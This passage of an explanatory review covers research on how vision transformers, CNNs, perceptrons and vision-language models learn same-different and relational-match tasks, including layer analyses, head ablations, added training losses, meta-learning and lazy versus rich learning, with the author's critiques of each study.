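The model receives two sample images, each called an "XXX", and must choose which of two further images is also an XXX. Each sample contains three objects that share a pattern, such as small-large-small. One candidate repeats the pattern with new objects (the relational match). The other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern (the object match). Neither is officially correct because the task measures a preference, so a low score doesn't prove that a model cannot detect the relation. Young children tend to prefer the object match but shift towards the relational match as they grow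 up.

Each of the 729 trials is shown with the candidates in both orders, so a model that always picks the first candidate scores 50%. The table shows how often some of the models chose the relational match, in percent.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
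| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |

Larger models usually chose the relational match more often, and step-by-step reasoning helped several of the weaker models a lot. The strongest models were already at ceiling, so it could not improve their scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. The task was harder when the samples shared only the number of objects, and GPT-5.4 chose the relational match 82.5% of the time in that version.

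Minegishi and colleagues also measured how similar the internal vectors for the four images were at each layer of the open models. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, the samples were closer to the object match than to the relational match. The relational match became the closer one about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. In the 0.8B model, which chose at chance, the object match stayed closer throughout.

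This resembles the two stages in CLIP, but the early stage has a different role. In CLIP, it produces the object codes that the later stage compares, whereas here similarity between objects favours a competing answer.

To find which attention heads determine the model's choice, Minegishi and colleagues swapped the outputs of single heads in Gemma-4-26B between trials that had the relational match in different positions. A few heads had most of the effect. Switching off the three that most favoured the relational match reduced how often the model chose it from 100% to 50% when it answered directly, but the rate stayed at 100% when it reasoned step by step. They conclude that direct answers depend on a competition between object and relational circuits, and that step-by-step reasoning uses a different mechanism.

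The drop to 50% doesn't fit a competition very well. If only the relational side had been removed, the model should have started choosing the object match, and the rate should have fallen towards zero. The model would score 50% by always giving the same letter. The trials in the swapping experiment differed in whether the answer was A or B, and the most important head is in one of the last layers, so these heads may carry the chosen letter rather than the relation.

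The researchers also switched off the top three relational heads in two Gemma models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from example grids and draws a new grid. Accuracy fell further than when they switched off three random heads. These puzzles have no A or B answers, so the result suggests that the relational heads do more than influence the choice between A and B. However, heads with a strong influence on one task may simply be important for many.

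## Why do some networks learn the relation and others fail?

Lepori and colleagues found the two-stage procedure in only some of their networks. They compared six vision transformers of nearly identical design, five pretrained in different ways and one starting from random weights. The table shows the size of each pretraining set, in millions of images, and each network's accuracy on each test, in percent. The photorealistic test uses the 3D scenes, and the networks received no training for it beyond the discrimination task.

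| Pretraining | Images | Discrimination | RMTS | Photorealistic | Two stages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 | Yes |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 | Yes, less cleanly |
| ImageNet | 14.2 | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 | Loosely |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 | No |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 | No |
| None | 0 | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 | No |

### Is it the amount of pretraining?

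The stages are clearest in the networks pretrained on the most images. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the stages result from scale rather than the training objective. They cite an earlier finding that vision transformers pretrained on more data tend to develop local attention in early layers and global attention in later ones.

The best support comes from comparing DINO with DINOv2, a closely related method trained on about 110 times as many images. DINOv2 has the stages and a much higher RMTS score. Adding the "same" and "different" directions described earlier also worked much less well in the ImageNet, DINO and MAE networks than in CLIP and DINOv2.

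MAE has no clear stages, yet it scores 93.4% on RMTS, more than the ImageNet network, which was trained on eleven times as many images. So a network can do fairly well on this task without the two-stage procedure.

The ranking of those three networks is not very stable, though. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only 32 of the 256 shape-colour combinations in training, MAE's score fell to 85.3% and DINO's rose to 94.7%. The advantage of the two large-scale networks is more stable. On combinations missing from training, CLIP scored 98.3% and DINOv2 94.7%, while the other three pretrained networks scored 84% to 85%.

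DINOv2 raises a different problem for the scale hypothesis. It shows both stages on the photorealistic images but scores no better than guessing, while CLIP, with less than three times as many pretraining images, scores 93.9%. The extra images alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. CLIP's captions may have helped, since they can attach the same word to very different views of an object. DINOv2 may also rank the images well but have its cutoff between same and different in the wrong place, as some networks did in the 2023 study. We can't tell which explanation is right from accuracy alone.

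The comparison also can't isolate the effect of scale, because the number of images, their content and the training objective all vary together. Only DINO and MAE used the same number of images. The image counts don't include how many times each network went through its images.

Other work suggests that the training objective matters, at least for finding objects. On the patch-grouping test of Li and colleagues, a large MAE model reached only 76.3%, not far above the 72.6% baseline, while a network of the same size trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2%. The smallest DINOv2 model reached 86.7%, more than the large CLIP model. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that DINO training produces more object-centred representations than supervised training does with the same architecture.

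Being good at grouping patches doesn't make a network good at comparing objects. MAE was the weakest at grouping but still did well on RMTS, while DINOv2 was the strongest but failed on the photorealistic images. Grouping is probably too easy in the RMTS images to make much difference, because each object sits in its own block of patches on a white background.

Scale can also mean the size of the network, which was nearly constant in the 2024 study. In the vision-language experiments of Minegishi and colleagues, performance did not always improve steadily with size. In the InternVL3 family, the models with 1 and 2 billion weights chose at chance. The 8-billion model fell below chance, choosing the relational match only 28.9% of the time, apparently because it had learned to match objects instead. The 38-billion model chose the relational match every time.

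### Do better object codes help?

A network that stores colour and shape separately should handle new combinations of them more easily. To test this, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned all six networks on images in which each of the 16 shapes appeared in only two colours. They measured this separation, or disentanglement, by how often the colour and shape swaps worked at the best layer. Networks with higher scores were more accurate on familiar combinations, new combinations, and entirely new shapes and colours.

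The correlation between disentanglement and accuracy on new combinations of colour and shape is weak evidence that disentanglement causes generalization. It rests on only six networks for the discrimination task and five for RMTS, where the researchers left out the network trained from scratch because it scored at chance. They also point out that some of the images used to find the colour and shape coordinates contained combinations missing from the network's own training, so the correlation is not very surprising. Finally, a swap counts as a success only if the network then gives the right answer, so a network that makes many mistakes will look less disentangled even if its codes are perfectly separate.

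However, there is a good theoretical reason to expect a connection. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks from scratch to name two properties of an object, such as its shape and colour. The networks did better on new combinations when the training data included more shapes, colours and combinations, but not when it only included more images of the same combinations. With enough variety, the networks' codes became roughly additive, so the code for a blue star was close to a "blue" vector plus a "star" vector.

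If codes are exactly additive, a network can work out a combination it has never encountered:

blue star = red star − red circle + blue circle

The "red" and "circle" parts cancel. Uselis and colleagues proved that, with such codes, two combinations for each shape and colour are enough for perfect generalization. Lepori and colleagues also used two colours per shape, and their CLIP network scored 98.5% on new combinations in the discrimination task. The pretrained networks that Uselis and colleagues tested, including CLIP and DINOv2, named the properties of new combinations better than chance but far from perfectly. Comparing two objects may need less precise codes than naming their properties.

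These results also suggest that the benefit attributed to scale might come from the variety of the images rather than their number. A collection of 400 million images probably contains far more combinations of properties than one of 1.28 million.

### Building the stages in

Lepori and colleagues also tried to produce the two stages directly. They trained transformers from scratch on the 32 combinations and added one or both of two extra terms to the training error, or "loss".

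The disentanglement loss applies at layer 3. One probe predicts an object's shape from one part of each token, another predicts its colour from the rest, and training adjusts the network to make both probes more accurate. This pushes the two properties into separate parts of the token.

The pipeline loss applies only to attention, so it influences where information goes but not how the network processes it. It encourages some heads to attend within objects in layers 3 to 5, and between the two objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For RMTS, it also encourages attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9. This sequence roughly follows the order in CLIP.

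The table gives accuracy in percent. "Familiar" and "new" refer to the shape-colour combinations in the test images.

| Task | Added loss | Training images | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Discrimination | Disentanglement | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Discrimination | Pipeline | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| RMTS | None | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RMTS | Disentanglement | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
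| RMTS | Pipeline | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| RMTS | Both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either the disentanglement loss or the pipeline loss is enough for discrimination, but RMTS needs both. This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the training and saw accuracy change. Not all of the evidence favours disentanglement, though. The pipeline loss did better than the disentanglement loss on new combinations in the discrimination task, where separate codes should help most.

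The researchers also removed parts of the pipeline loss to see which ones matter. For discrimination, encouraging attention within objects gave 88.8% on familiar combinations, encouraging attention between objects gave 91.1%, and doing both gave 93.9%.

On RMTS, the network trained with every loss scored 91.4% here, though the main results give 94.1% for what should be the same setup. Accuracy fell to 87.7% without the term for attention within objects and to 83.2% without the term for attention between pairs. Removing either the disentanglement loss or the term for attention within a pair reduced it to about 50%, while a network with only those two terms reached 85.6%. So the network needed extra losses to learn to encode the objects and compare the members of each pair, but it learned to compare the two pairs mostly without one.

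The networks without added losses hardly learned their training images, with an accuracy of 49.2% on those for RMTS. In the 2023 study, transformers trained from scratch memorized their training images completely. Lepori and colleagues describe a single learning rate of one millionth for all their networks, which is typical for fine-tuning but very low for training from random weights. The added losses may have helped partly by giving these networks a stronger training signal. A comparison with a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain depends on the stages themselves.

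The added losses also didn't fully replace pretraining. The network trained with both losses scored 77.4% on new combinations in RMTS. The pretrained DINO and MAE networks scored about 85%, although neither has clear stages.

### Changing the training method

Gupta and colleagues kept the small CNN designs from 2018, used no pretraining, and changed only the training method. Their images showed ten kinds of object: the original squiggles and the nine sets made by Puebla and Bowers.

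With ordinary training on all ten kinds, the networks mostly scored about 50%, even on new images of the same kinds. The researchers then used meta-learning, which divides the training images into small "episodes". Each episode contains one kind of object and has a support set of 4 to 10 labelled images and a query set of 3 more. Training has two loops:

1. In the inner loop, a copy of the network takes a learning step on the support set. If the starting weights are *θ*, the adapted weights are *φ* = *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*), where ∇*L* is the direction that increases the error fastest and *α* is the size of the step.
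2. In the outer loop, the program measures the error of the adapted copy on the query set. It then changes the original weights *θ* so that the next copy will do better after its own step.

Ordinary training reduces a network's error on the images it has just processed. Meta-learning adjusts the starting weights so that, in each episode, learning from a few images helps with other images. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this favours abstract features, because sameness is useful in every episode, while the angles of a particular polygon are unlikely to be useful in many.

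The six-layer network became almost perfect on new images of all ten kinds, while the two-layer network stayed at chance on most of them. Both training methods used the same images, about 100,000 of them, with 1,000 episodes for each kind of object. Kim and colleagues had used a million images per problem.

In the harder test mentioned earlier, the researchers trained the six-layer network on nine kinds of object and tested it on the tenth. The network had trouble with arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes. These had also been the hardest kinds for ResNets, which did worse than the six-layer network on all three. The six-layer network did worst on bent lines, but still scored consistently above chance.

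The comparison with ResNets may slightly overstate the benefit of meta-learning. Gupta and colleagues describe a network that trains on an episode's support set before it makes predictions. If they tested the tenth kind in the same way, the network had several labelled examples of the new objects, which the ResNets did not. Even a few examples could correct a badly placed cutoff, a common reason for failure in the 2023 study. The result still shows that these CNNs can learn the relation in a fairly general form, and that their failure in 2018 was not simply due to their design.

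### How much the internal features change

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, studied an even simpler network, a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit receives the whole input, and the network has no filters, attention or built-in way to separate objects.

They first showed that four hidden units can be enough. Each object is a list of numbers. Call the sum of the first object's numbers *a* and the sum of the second's *b*. The four units compute *a* + *b*, −*a* − *b*, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output gives the first two units a weight of 1 and the last two a weight of −*ρ*, so it is

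*f* = |*a* + *b*| − *ρ*|*a* − *b*|

The network answers "same" if *f* is positive. Suppose *ρ* is 10. If both objects have a sum of 3, *f* is 6 − 0 = 6, and the answer is "same". If the sums are 3 and 1, *f* is 4 − 20 = −16, and the answer is "different". But if the sums are 3 and 2.9, *f* is 5.9 − 1 = 4.9, and the network wrongly answers "same".

The network classifies identical pairs correctly unless their sum is exactly zero. For random different pairs, its chance of being right is (2/π) arctan *ρ*, which is 50% when *ρ* is 1, about 94% when it is 10, and over 99% when it is 100.

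This small network has a similarity threshold, like the CLIP ViT in the 2023 study. Its units that compute *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* work like the "subtraction templates" that Kim and colleagues proposed.

Whether training finds such a solution depends on learning richness, Tong and Pehlevan's term for how much the network's internal features change during training. They control richness by dividing the network's output by a constant. When the constant is tiny, very small changes to the weights are enough to fit the training examples, so the features stay almost as random as they began, which is called "lazy" learning. With a larger constant, the features have to change substantially, and learning is "rich".

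In the rich case, the hidden units developed the same pattern of sums and differences as the hand-built network. The theory predicts about 91% accuracy on new objects after training on pairs made from only three objects, and about 97% after five, regardless of the length of the list of numbers describing each object. Simulations agreed closely with these predictions, which is important because the theory relies on some simplifications and approximations. A lazy network can also learn the task, but the number of training objects it needs may grow with the square of the list's length. In simulations, it often needed hundreds or thousands.

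Tong and Pehlevan then tried three kinds of image:

- For the black-and-white square patterns from the 2018 study, richer networks needed fewer training patterns, and the richest stayed perfect as the images grew.
- For shapes made of five joined squares, where a rotated copy counts as "same", richer networks again learned from fewer shapes, though larger images reduced their accuracy somewhat.
- For pairs of photographs, "same" meant that both belonged to one category, such as two different pictures of a bicycle. The perceptron received features from a pretrained CNN. Richer networks generally did better, but the richest did worst, possibly because it overfitted the training images.

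The square patterns were easier here than in 2018 because they could only occupy the cells of a grid. The standard five-by-five grid allows just 300 pairs of positions, so the number of arrangements was much less of an obstacle. The split between rich and lazy learning is also a simplification. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* that it hides many kinds of feature learning, which depend on the architecture, data and training algorithm.

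### Which explanations conflict?

Most of these explanations are compatible. Broad pretraining can give a network useful object codes before it trains on the task. A network with random weights has to build them during that training, so it makes sense that rich learning, added losses and meta-learning can all help. Even good pretrained features may need to change, which would explain why CLIP's frozen features transferred poorly from squiggles in the 2023 study.

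The idea that large-scale pretraining is necessary conflicts with the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose CNNs had none. Such pretraining may still be necessary for an ordinary transformer to match CLIP on photorealistic images, a much harder test. The two-stage procedure isn't strictly necessary either, given MAE's score on RMTS, but it seems to be associated with better performance on new combinations.

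CLIP and DINOv2 may have done so well because of scale or because of their training objectives, and the comparison of six networks doesn't show which. Researchers could separate the two by pretraining one transformer design with each objective on the same images, then repeating this with smaller and larger image sets. Varying the number of combinations while keeping the number of images fixed would also show whether scale itself matters or whether it helps mainly by adding variety.
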